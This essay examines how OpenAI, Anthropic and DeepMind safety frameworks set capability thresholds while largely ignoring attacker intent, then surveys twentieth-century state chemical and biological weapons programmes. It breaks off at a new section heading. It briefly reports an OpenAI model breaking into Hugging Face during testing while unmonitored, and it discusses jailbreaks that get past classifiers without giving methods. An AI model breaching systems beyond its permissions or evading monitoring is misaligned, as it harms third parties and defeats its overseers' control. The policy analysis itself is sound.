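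OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria is about whether anyone has tried or wants to cause the harm. "Plausible" means only that OpenAI can identify a causal path to the harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar thresholds for Claude, the company's family of models. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new weapons, and Anthropic changed its wording between February and July 2026. The earlier version covered systems that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes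 such as COVID-19. The later version covers systems that could replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic gives the example of a team that uses a model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which Anthropic considers realistic for threat actors.

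The new wording is easier to test, but it relies on an empirical claim about what has stopped people from developing such weapons. If most capable teams haven't wanted to develop them, replacing the specialist removes a barrier that few of those teams were trying to cross.

Anthropic treats harm caused by the AI system itself differently. The threshold is still based on capability and covers systems that could carry out serious sabotage "if directed toward this goal". But the company also says the case for safety will probably draw on evidence about propensity, such as whether models tend to deceive or sabotage their users. Researchers can test a model's propensities by putting it through the same situation thousands of times, which they can't do with a terrorist.

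The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its threshold for weapons of mass destruction partly in terms of additional expected harm. Expected harm depends in part on how likely someone is to try to cause it, so testing a model alone can't establish that it has crossed the threshold. Draft guidance on misuse, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2025, comes closer to addressing intent by advising developers to write threat profiles describing which actors might misuse a model and for what purpose.

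### Anthropic's case on biological weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, goes beyond thresholds and rates the risk that remains after safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, it rates the contribution of the company's models to catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". It also explains why Anthropic treats this threat as a priority, and that argument goes roughly like this:

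1. Individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder.
2. Chemical or biological weapons could make such an attempt far deadlier.
3. A sufficiently capable AI model could raise novices to the level of experts in producing them.
4. Terrorist attacks with these weapons have so far been rare, with limited casualties.
5. Preliminary analysis suggests that AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks, though the methods are very uncertain.
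6. Pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history. COVID-19, for example, cost trillions of dollars.
7. Therefore even a modest increase in the risk should be a high priority.

Step 1 includes intent but does not quantify it. Only step 4 provides evidence of how often people act on that intent with these weapons, and it suggests that they seldom do. Anthropic accepts this but argues that the potential damage is "concerning enough to warrant taking action". It adds that defences against biological weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without warning.

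Expected deaths depend on the probability of an attack as well as its severity, so severity alone can't support the conclusion, although the argument seems to rest on it. Anthropic says that the expected harm is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small", which is true only if the rate isn't *too* small, and it gives no figure. It says that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and at other times reasons informally.

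Anthropic also has a rule that bears on step 4. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Its reason in this case is that AI could remove bottlenecks in knowledge and skill. (For the same reason it leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of the analysis for now, since access to materials limits those more than knowledge does.)

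The argument depends most on the premise that chemical and biological attacks have been rare largely because would-be attackers didn't know how to carry them out. Anthropic doesn't state this premise outright. If the attacks have been rare because hardly anyone wanted to use such weapons, or because killers found guns and bombs more convenient, a model that teaches these methods better would change much less. Anthropic doesn't argue for one explanation over the others when it describes the threat.

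The "very low" rating depends little on the rarity of terrorists. Anthropic argues that its weaker models could give attackers little help even with full access. For its stronger models, it relies on safeguards, especially classifiers, which are separate systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous answers. An attacker would need a jailbreak, a way of getting past those safeguards. Anthropic thinks the threat would be "very significant" without them, because jailbreaks that work on most other models are widely known.

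Anthropic considers in detail what an attacker would do after deciding to attack, but it doesn't estimate how many people get as far as looking for a jailbreak. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on nearly every relevant question and leave the model's abilities intact. It thinks an attacker is unlikely to buy one on the black market, partly because doing so would increase the risk of being caught. The seller would also have to avoid buyers who might report the jailbreak to Anthropic, which pays up to $45,000 for a new one that works across its test questions.

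In the report, Anthropic is fairly careful about missing evidence. It learned of no publicly known jailbreak of this kind between May 2025, when it introduced improved classifiers, and the report's publication. Its investigators found none in private forums either, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may not have got into the right forums. It also admits that fixing the jailbreaks its own testers found took longer than it had hoped.

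Anthropic is more explicit about intent for new kinds of weapon. A well-resourced team would have to break international agreements and succeed in developing the weapon, and then somebody would have to release it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". Yet it rates this risk as "low" with substantial uncertainty, one level higher than its rating for known weapons. This makes sense only if the ratings reflect severity and uncertainty as well as likelihood.

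### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry (2024) propose a way of sorting such evidence in *The PPOu Framework*. For a given malicious use, they ask whether an AI system can be used for it at all (plausibility), how well the system does it (performance), and whether people actually use the system that way (observed use).

A tester who gets a model to explain one step of an attack provides evidence of plausibility. Most results that companies publish are about performance. Examples are Beam's 52% on the virology exam and the scores of about 0.89 and 0.91 that Anthropic's best models got on two long virology tasks, for which the company had set a threshold of 0.8. Trials that compare novices with and without a model's help measure performance more realistically. Evidence of observed use comes from police cases and companies' reports about banned accounts.

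Company thresholds are based almost entirely on performance. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion nearly guarantees this, because a capability can't qualify without a test. Performance is a poor guide to observed use, since people can ignore a tool that works well or keep using one that works badly.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how little observed use counts in choosing what to track. The company detects and disrupts influence operations that use its products, yet in 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because the harms didn't fit its definition of severe, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biology stayed, although OpenAI said at the time that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. That is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes, but it means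 readers can infer almost nothing from the list about how often people attempt each harm.

Evidence about how AI models perform in biology used to be much weaker. Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found the studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. They concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Since then, researchers have run larger and better controlled trials, and the models have improved greatly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, beat the human baseline on all four biology research tasks that Anthropic took from the LAB-Bench test.

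Peppin and colleagues also wanted a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and that demand has held up better. Anthropic writes that strong test results are hard to translate into an estimate of how much Claude would help someone with a complex project lasting months. Anthropic is unsure who the attackers would be or how skilled they would be, and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. The tests also use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

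### Marginal risk

The idea of marginal risk entered this debate largely through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they asked how much danger a model that anyone can download adds to what already exists. A model that can recite a virology textbook seems less alarming given that libraries already have the textbook. They found that the research then available was not enough to determine the added danger for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

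How much risk a model seems to add depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. These fixed dates matter because small gains can add up. If each model raised a novice's chance of success by 20% and were compared only with its predecessor, no single release would look dramatic, but after ten of them the chance would be about six times as high.

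Companies also use marginal risk in another sense, to compare their own models with their rivals'. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any one model would not reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the five together created all of the danger.

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by also judging absolute risk, meaning the risk if every developer had models and safeguards like its own. It thinks the risk for known weapons is "very low but not negligible" on both measures. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

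OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) left out most of these conditions when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

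Neither comparison provides the missing estimate of intent. Comparing a model with a search engine measures uplift, which becomes a risk only when someone with bad aims uses it.

### The case for thresholds

Companies can reply that a threshold triggers precautions and doesn't forecast an attack. OpenAI says developers may need significant safeguards against new kinds of severe harm "that have never been realized". The company also has no way to test the aims of every stranger who might use a model. If the harm is a pandemic, a developer that waited to observe such use would be too late to prevent it.

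This is how a lock designer reasons, and it is sound for designing locks. It also fits how the companies behave when they are unsure. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Someone who acts because they can't rule out a danger is taking a precaution without predicting that the danger is real.

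AI companies already make some judgments about users' intent. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, which means arguing that the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. The companies can't be certain what someone intends, but they can judge that a pharmaceutical chemist with a known employer is less likely to cause harm than an anonymous user. They could also attempt rough estimates for larger groups.

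Developers will have more need to estimate how likely people are to attempt deliberate harm as precautions use more computing power and hinder more legitimate work. A cost-benefit test of those precautions has to include that likelihood. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. In its February report, Anthropic hadn't extended its classifiers to all the research that might contribute to new weapons, because doing so could hold back useful biology. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would also pass a cost-benefit test for society. By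 July, it was promising to cover the most likely routes.

### How thresholds are reported and used

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains this in terms of capability. "With the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Axios reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". This wording presents the capability as a risk without mentioning who would use it or what the safeguards would stop.

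OpenAI deserves some of the blame for this confusion. Fortune notes that OpenAI had promised under its earlier rules not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Reporters had therefore learned to read the levels as measures of risk. OpenAI tried to separate capabilities from risks in its 2025 framework, but it kept the alarming labels.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections. The release makes more sense if "Critical" describes what the model can do before anyone adds safeguards than if it means that the model itself is a critical risk. Whether those safeguards are good enough is a separate question.

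The threshold did lead to precautions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and isolated work involving Astra more strictly. It acted partly on evidence about Astra's capabilities and partly because a different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious weakness of capability thresholds, because a company that adds safeguards only when a model seems capable enough will fail to protect against a capable model that it underestimates.

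OpenAI has since put more emphasis on monitoring how models behave. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers alignment testing and close monitoring when the company uses models internally. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. In August, OpenAI had also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but two weeks before the company labeled Astra Critical, it was still describing the update as future work.

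GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Applying that definition takes some judgement of likelihood. But the law requires the largest developers to publish how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that *could* pose such a risk. A company can therefore comply by measuring capability carefully and saying little about intent.

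The law doesn't ban a model for crossing a threshold, so it is consistent with the precautionary reading. But officials could later mistake a list of crossed thresholds for a list of likely attacks, and Axios' wording makes that mistake easier. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its "Risk tiers" section covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

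Anthropic has moved some way from fixed thresholds towards estimating risk directly. It originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026 it has instead published regular reports on how capabilities, threats and safeguards combine. It says it can't follow its recommendations for the whole industry on its own. Critics can fairly call this a weaker promise, but the reports give Anthropic a natural place to publish a range for how many people try to make biological weapons each decade, and to state what evidence would change that estimate.

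## State weapons programmes whose weapons were never used

Anthropic's argument about biological weapons depends on the idea that would-be attackers have mostly lacked the knowledge to make them. State programmes partly test that idea. Several governments had money, laboratories and thousands of trained staff, but most never used the biological weapons they worked on. Some could have killed a great many people and chose not to, while others had much less capability than their enemies feared.

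Carus (2017), in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, checked the sources behind experts' lists of known and suspected programmes. He found 23 countries that had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme. Three more considered one but decided against it, and 18 others on the lists never had one, which suggests that experts have often suspected the wrong countries. The number of active programmes ranged from none in 1920 to perhaps eight in 1990. Most programmes were small and crude, and Carus argues that only the United States and the Soviet Union became able to kill with biological weapons on a scale similar to nuclear weapons.

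At least four of the 23 countries, or about one in six, used biological agents or face serious allegations that they did. Germany infected animals during the First World War, Japan attacked Chinese soldiers and civilians, and Rhodesia and South Africa allegedly carried out small attacks in the 1970s and 1980s. Only Japan made large attacks on people, and neither of the two countries that could have killed on a nuclear scale did so. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) found that some reported uses never took place or have little evidence behind them, so these counts could change.

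The table compares eight cases, including two of chemical weapons.

| Programme | Dates | What was ready | Used? | Best-supported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, biological | 1940–45 | 5 million anthrax cattle cakes, but no usable anthrax bomb | No | Leaders wanted it only for retaliation, and the bomb wasn't finished |
| Germany, nerve agents | Large-scale production 1942–45 | Thousands of tons of tabun | No | Fear of retaliation, along with shortages |
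| United States, biological | 1943–69 | Tested weapons and large factories | No | Doubts about military value, especially once it had nuclear weapons |
| Soviet Union, biological | 1920s to about 1992 | Weapons and the capacity to make far more | No confirmed use in war | Unclear, but probably meant for all-out war |
| Iraq, biological | Mid-1980s to 1991 | About 160 filled bombs and 25 filled missile warheads | No | Fear of overwhelming retaliation |
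| Japan, biological (Unit 731) | 1932–45 | Crude weapons | Yes, in China | China could not reply in kind |
| Iraq, chemical | 1980s | Mustard gas and nerve agents | Yes, on Iranians and Iraqi Kurds | Military advantage and little fear of punishment |
| South Africa, chemical and biological | 1981–95 | Poisons for killing individuals | Yes, on a small scale | Secret killing of the government's opponents |

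### The governments that used them

Japan's Unit 731, under General Shiro Ishii, shows how much harm a crude weapon can do. The University of Bradford's *The History of Offensive Biological Weapons Programmes* describes the weapons Japan used over China as crude. Yet Frischknecht's *The History of Biological Warfare* estimates that disease agents and toxins killed several tens of thousands of people in twentieth-century warfare, mainly in these attacks. Ishii had an occupying army around him, years to work and many available victims. He also experimented on prisoners, from 1938 to 1945 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Japan*.

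Iraq began using chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the early 1980s, and in March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of its own citizens. Iran had little ability to retaliate with gas, and foreign governments did little to punish Iraq.

South Africa's programme, Project Coast, focused more on poisoning individuals than on arming the military. Its scientists supplied covert units that attacked opponents of apartheid. In 1989, agents put poison on the clothes of the churchman Frank Chikane, who nearly died. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also mentions an alleged use of cholera by the South African military. A threat model limited to mass attacks would have missed nearly everything this programme did.

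### Weapons that were less than they seemed

In 1942, British scientists at Porton Down began filling cattle cakes with anthrax so that Britain could retaliate against German livestock if Germany used germs first. They had five million cakes by 1943, according to TWZ's *The British Had a Plan to Drop Anthrax-Laced Cattle Feed Over Germany*. But *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* (Jones and Lewis, 1987) quotes a secret review from October 1944 in which the responsible sub-committee wrote of the cakes that "no great importance is attached to this project".

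The more serious weapon was an anthrax bomb. Churchill approved an order for half a million of them from America in March 1944, when planners thought that number would be enough to attack six large German cities. By October, the sub-committee thought Britain would need eight times as many, because the anthrax was much weaker than the specification. It also reported that Britain couldn't fight this kind of war effectively before the spring of 1945, and that nobody had yet shown that producing the bomb was feasible. A German spy who learned only of the order for 500,000 bombs would have thought Britain had a capability it didn't have.

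The cakes were therefore an unused capability, at least against cows, but the bomb was unfinished. This difference affects what their non-use can show. *Chemical and biological weapons*, an editorial from July 2026, suggests that fear of retaliation in kind may explain why nobody used germs on a mass scale in the Second World War. A simpler explanation for Britain and Germany is that Britain had no effective germ weapon against people and Germany never built a comparable offensive programme.

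The historian Barton Bernstein suspected that Britain's leaders had considered striking first once they had a working bomb, partly because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Jones and Lewis reply that announcing a weapon before it existed would have invited an attack. Jones had headed scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry during the war, so he was defending former colleagues, but the documents mostly support him. In November 1944, the sub-committee's secretary wrote that the less effective the weapons proved, the better pleased his side would be, since it wanted them only for retaliation.

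The American programme got much further. By September 1945 it had mass-produced several disease agents in pilot plants, field-tested a new bomb and built large factories, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview*. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that the main research centre employed about 4,000 people. A review of *Britain and Biological Warfare*, Brian Balmer's history of the British programme, compares that programme with the Soviet one and concludes that such work takes huge resources and may still fail.

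### Why money and instructions weren't enough

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the fullest explanation of these failures in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She emphasises tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. A cook who has made bread for 20 years can tell by touch when the dough is wrong, but a beginner can't learn that from a recipe. Working with living organisms takes a lot of tacit knowledge because the organisms vary and can behave differently in a new laboratory.

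Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that individual skill is not enough. Building a weapon takes people with different skills, so a programme has to recruit them, keep them together for years and let them learn from each other's mistakes. Secrecy interferes with this because it stops people from talking. A frightening boss does too, because subordinates who expect punishment hide their failures. She thinks problems like these hurt Iraq's programme more than any lack of equipment.

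Even the Soviet Union had trouble transferring production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff had written procedures and help from people who had worked on the original weapon, but they still needed several years to make it work. This suggests that the written procedures didn't contain all the necessary knowledge.

But the Stepnogorsk team did eventually succeed, so the need for tacit knowledge can make weapons work harder without making it impossible. This difficulty can also shrink. Commercial kits and automated equipment have replaced some skills that biologists once learned by hand, and an AI model that diagnoses failed experiments might replace others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases mostly date from before 1995, so they don't show how much of the difficulty remains.

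Her work does show that threat assessments often take capability for granted. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, describes American government studies that simulated the spread of germs over a city millions of times, varying the wind, the temperature and many other conditions. All of them assumed a high-quality weapon, and none discussed who could make or obtain one. The simulations may have been excellent, but the studies assessed neither capability nor intent.

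### Germany, Iraq and the fear of retaliation

On 15 May 1943, Otto Ambros, a chemist and senior figure at the German company IG Farben, briefed Hitler on poison gas. Germany had begun mass production of tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than the gases of the First World War. In testimony recorded in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Volume VII*, Ambros said that for most types of gas Germany couldn't meet even half of the General Staff's requirements. Hitler asked what the other side was doing and said Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that foreigners probably knew about it too. By his own account, he warned that if Germany used its special gases, other countries would soon make them in much larger quantities.

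Ambros was wrong about what foreigners knew, and he may have been lying. HistoryNet reports that a researcher named Dinan searched the chemistry literature from 1896 to 1912, which covers the date Ambros had given for tabun's publication, and found no mention of tabun. IG Farben had patented the nerve agent in secret. The Allies did have plenty of older gases, so Hitler had good reason to expect a gas attack in return. But if Ambros's warning influenced him, an Allied capability that didn't exist helped deter him.

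Ambros gave this account while on trial for war crimes, which is an obvious weakness. The judges nonetheless wrote, in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Volume VIII*, that he "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler" from using gas. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points to more mundane causes: many of the newest agents weren't in deliverable form when the war began, early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials became scarce. Legro also thinks that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

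The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* lists more possible explanations. A British gas attack had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918. Hermann Göring said after the war that the army relied on horses for transport and that no gas masks would fit them. All of these explanations could be partly true, and a single war isn't enough to determine how much each one mattered.

Iraq provides a better comparison because the same ruler, Saddam Hussein, used gas on some enemies but not on others. By January 1991, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive his army out of Kuwait, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and sent them to separate sites. President Bush warned Iraq of severe consequences if it used such weapons. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later told UN inspectors that his government had taken this as a nuclear threat. Iraq then fired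 dozens of missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, all with conventional warheads. Three years earlier, it had been gassing Iranians and Kurds, who couldn't make a similar threat.

Iraq's restraint in 1991 is good evidence for deterrence, although the weapons may also have been a last resort. Iraqi officials said that commanders had orders to launch them if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. No such attack came, and the coalition stopped far short of the capital. Iraq's restraint is therefore little evidence of what it would have done if its government had been about to fall.

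### Military value, habit and taboo

Fear of retaliation can't explain every case. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, list wars in which one side had little reason to fear a reply in kind and still refrained from chemical warfare. Their examples include the French in Algeria, the Americans in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviets in Afghanistan. Some of these examples are less clear-cut, since American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and the Soviet record in Afghanistan remains disputed. But fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain why the United States didn't gas Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been enormously effective.

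The weapons may also have gone unused because they weren't very useful. Gas drifts with the wind and hampers the attacker's own troops, while germs take days to make anyone ill. Such arguments helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons in November 1969, and they were easier to accept because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Its biological weapons worked, so a lack of capability can't explain why it never used them.

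However, the usefulness of chemical and biological weapons depends on the enemy. An article at War on the Rocks argues that they have considerable value against insurgents, citing Rhodesia and Syria. Price and Tannenwald note that militaries have often judged chemical weapons favourably. Doubts about usefulness explain why a superpower might prefer other weapons, but not why a government fighting guerrillas would leave gas in storage.

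The political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* compares restraint in chemical warfare, the bombing of civilians and submarine warfare during the Second World War. The restraint on gas largely held in Europe, while the other two collapsed. The comparison is useful because the same governments were fighting the same war, and retaliation was possible in all three areas. Legro argues that the difference came from organisational culture, meaning each military's settled beliefs about how to fight. Air forces had built themselves around bombing, but most armies treated gas as a nuisance and hadn't trained to rely on it.

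Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared, but argue that this was because decades of public disgust, along with the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using gas and germs in war, had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon. They also ask why the fear of gas should have restrained leaders more than the fear of firebombing, which could be just as horrible. A taboo specific to gas would explain the difference, and on this view it also helped deterrence to work.

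The taboo didn't stop everyone. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq later used it against Iran, all against people who couldn't reply in kind. Governments seem to have rarely used these weapons against anyone who could retaliate with something similar, and they often spared even those who couldn't. Fear of retaliation fits the first half of this pattern well. Military culture and taboo are the best candidates for explaining the second half, but they are hard to tell apart because an army's habits partly reflect what its society finds disgusting.

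Individual leaders mattered too, but those on the same side often disagreed. In July 1944, Churchill wanted to consider using gas in response to Germany's new missiles. British intelligence had estimated the V-2 rocket's warhead at three to seven tons, when it was actually one ton, and feared up to 4,000 civilian casualties from each hit. Jones and Lewis recount that when Churchill proposed threatening Germany with gas at a meeting on 18 July, several people objected firmly and nobody supported him. He gave way. In Germany, by Ambros's account, Hitler didn't want to use gas, while Goebbels, Bormann and the labour leader Robert Ley did. When an analyst asks what a state intends, its leaders may therefore still be arguing about it.

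### A hidden arsenal and an imaginary one

Analysts have found missile programmes easier to assess than biological weapons programmes, because a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. This difficulty led to two famous mistakes, one an overestimate and the other an underestimate.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which banned such weapons but had no inspections. It then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until the work employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. In fact, the anthrax had leaked from a military plant, so the programme caused deaths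 without its weapons being used.

The real size of the Soviet germ weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. The earlier underestimate seems to have been partly due to mirror-imaging, the error Team B had complained about. American leaders had decided that germ weapons weren't worth having, and it was natural to suppose that Soviet leaders would agree. The lack of proof also seemed more reassuring than it should have, given how little outsiders could see.

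In their October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that most parts of its biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

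The analysts had some reason to expect the worst. Saddam Hussein had used gas, built biological weapons in secret and lied to inspectors for years. The trouble came from how they used that history to fill gaps in the evidence on capability:

1. Iraq had wanted these weapons before, so analysts assumed it still did.
2. Iraq couldn't prove that it had destroyed all its old stocks, so analysts suspected that it was hiding some.
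3. Equipment with both civilian and military uses then looked like part of a weapons programme.
4. An informant code-named Curveball described mobile germ laboratories, and his story fitted what analysts already believed. He had made it up.
5. The growing pile of evidence seemed to confirm that Iraq wanted the weapons.

The last step counts the same assumption twice. If analysts read an ambiguous purchase as sinister because they think Iraq has bad intentions, they can't then use the purchase as new evidence of those intentions. Ten pieces of evidence interpreted this way may be hardly stronger than one. Analysts using Bayes' rule could still have started with a strong suspicion of Iraq, but they would have had to ask how often a country without weapons would buy the same equipment.

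Saddam Hussein made Iraq's capability harder to judge by being ambiguous about whether it still had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to think it might. A government with no capability can behave as if it has one, so suspicious behaviour is weaker evidence of capability than it seems.

Outsiders still know little about current programmes. Leitenberg wrote in 2018 that the American government's estimate of the number of countries with programmes had been down to perhaps six since 2005 or 2006, and that Russia, China, Iran and Israel might all still be running theirs.

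### How suspicion can create a weapons programme

A government that infers hostile intent from a rival's capability may respond by building the same capability. Britain set up its first committee on germ warfare in 1936 because of reports that Germany was exploring the field, and it began work on weapons in 1940. The German programme it was preparing to answer hardly existed. In October 1944 the sub-committee still had no reliable evidence of an imminent German attack, but it thought cancelling the work would be unwise.

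The Soviet case was more dangerous. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's announcement was a trick and the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. He changed his mind only after he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no weapons work.

The United States had apparently encouraged Soviet officials to believe that its biological weapons programme continued in secret. Garthoff, the historian of the CIA's forecasts, has described an operation in which American agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false reports to that effect. If the reports were meant to waste Soviet resources, they may have worked, but they would have done so by giving Soviet officials another argument for building biological weapons.

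The suspicion that the United States had a hidden arsenal helped Soviet weapons scientists and officers justify an enormous expansion of their programme. It would be too strong to say that it caused the programme, which began in the 1920s, well before the American one. The scientists and officers also had careers to protect, which made the belief convenient. It was hard to refute because American vaccine laboratories had to handle the same germs as a weapons laboratory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has raised a milder concern about more recent work, arguing that growth in American biodefence research seems to encourage similar research elsewhere.

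In September 2026, Nathan Paxton applied this kind of reasoning to AI in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*. American politicians and AI executives want to keep their country's lead in AI and stop China from sharing in the benefits. Some prominent people also say that AI has a 10 to 25% chance of ending humanity. Paxton thinks Chinese leaders who hear both messages could see their exclusion as a threat, whatever reassurances the United States offers. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. China might then revise its view of American intentions on biological weapons, even if American laboratories had not changed their work.

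The Soviet example makes this mechanism believable, but Paxton doesn't show that Chinese leaders have reacted this way. The comparison is also loose, because the Soviets believed in a specific secret weapons programme, while China would have to infer one from a general lead in AI. Paxton also says that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, which is a good reason for Chinese officials not to draw that inference. They might not be so careful, though, since American analysts in 2002 weren't.

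If he is right, a threat model can affect the threat it describes. A report that treats a rival's AI models as a likely source of biological weapons could make the rival's officials wonder why its authors are thinking about such weapons. This is a reason to state the evidence on intent separately and to let outsiders see safeguards where possible.

### From governments to individuals

Two or three dozen governments are a poor sample for predicting the behaviour of millions of people, and a small one even for predicting the behaviour of governments. If the United States and the Soviet Union each had the means of mass killing for 20 years without using it, those 40 country-years would still be compatible, by the rule of three, with a yearly chance of use as high as about 7% for each country.

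The reasons for restraint also apply unevenly to individuals. Threats of retaliation work on a government because an enemy can bomb its cities, but an anonymous attacker may expect to escape, and a suicidal one may not care. Churchill had to persuade his advisers, whereas a person acting alone has nobody to overrule him. The taboo may apply better, since most individuals have also grown up thinking of poison and disease as especially vile, although a few may be attracted to them for that reason.

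Possession is also weaker evidence of intent to attack when the owner is a government. Britain made its cattle cakes to retaliate if Germany used germ weapons first, and many governments have built weapons in the hope of never using them. Private individuals have no comparable use for a deterrent. A person who secretly prepares a germ weapon is therefore much more likely to intend an attack than a government that does the same, and a low rate of use among armed governments shouldn't reassure anyone about that person.

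The evidence on difficulty is more reassuring. If governments with thousands of staff struggled for years, a novice working alone would probably do worse, even with good written instructions. But an individual might need far less than an army does. Someone who wants to kill a few people and frighten the rest doesn't need a weapon that works over a city, just as South Africa's poisoners didn't.

Individuals can sometimes avoid the difficult work of making a weapon by taking what a state has already made. Leitenberg found no case in which staff or materials from the Soviet, Iraqi or South African biological programmes reached a terrorist group. Chemical weapons have a worse record. Leonid Rink, one of the few Soviet chemists who made the nerve agents known as Novichok, illegally kept some and passed a vial to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman.

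## Terrorist groups and the weapons they could have used

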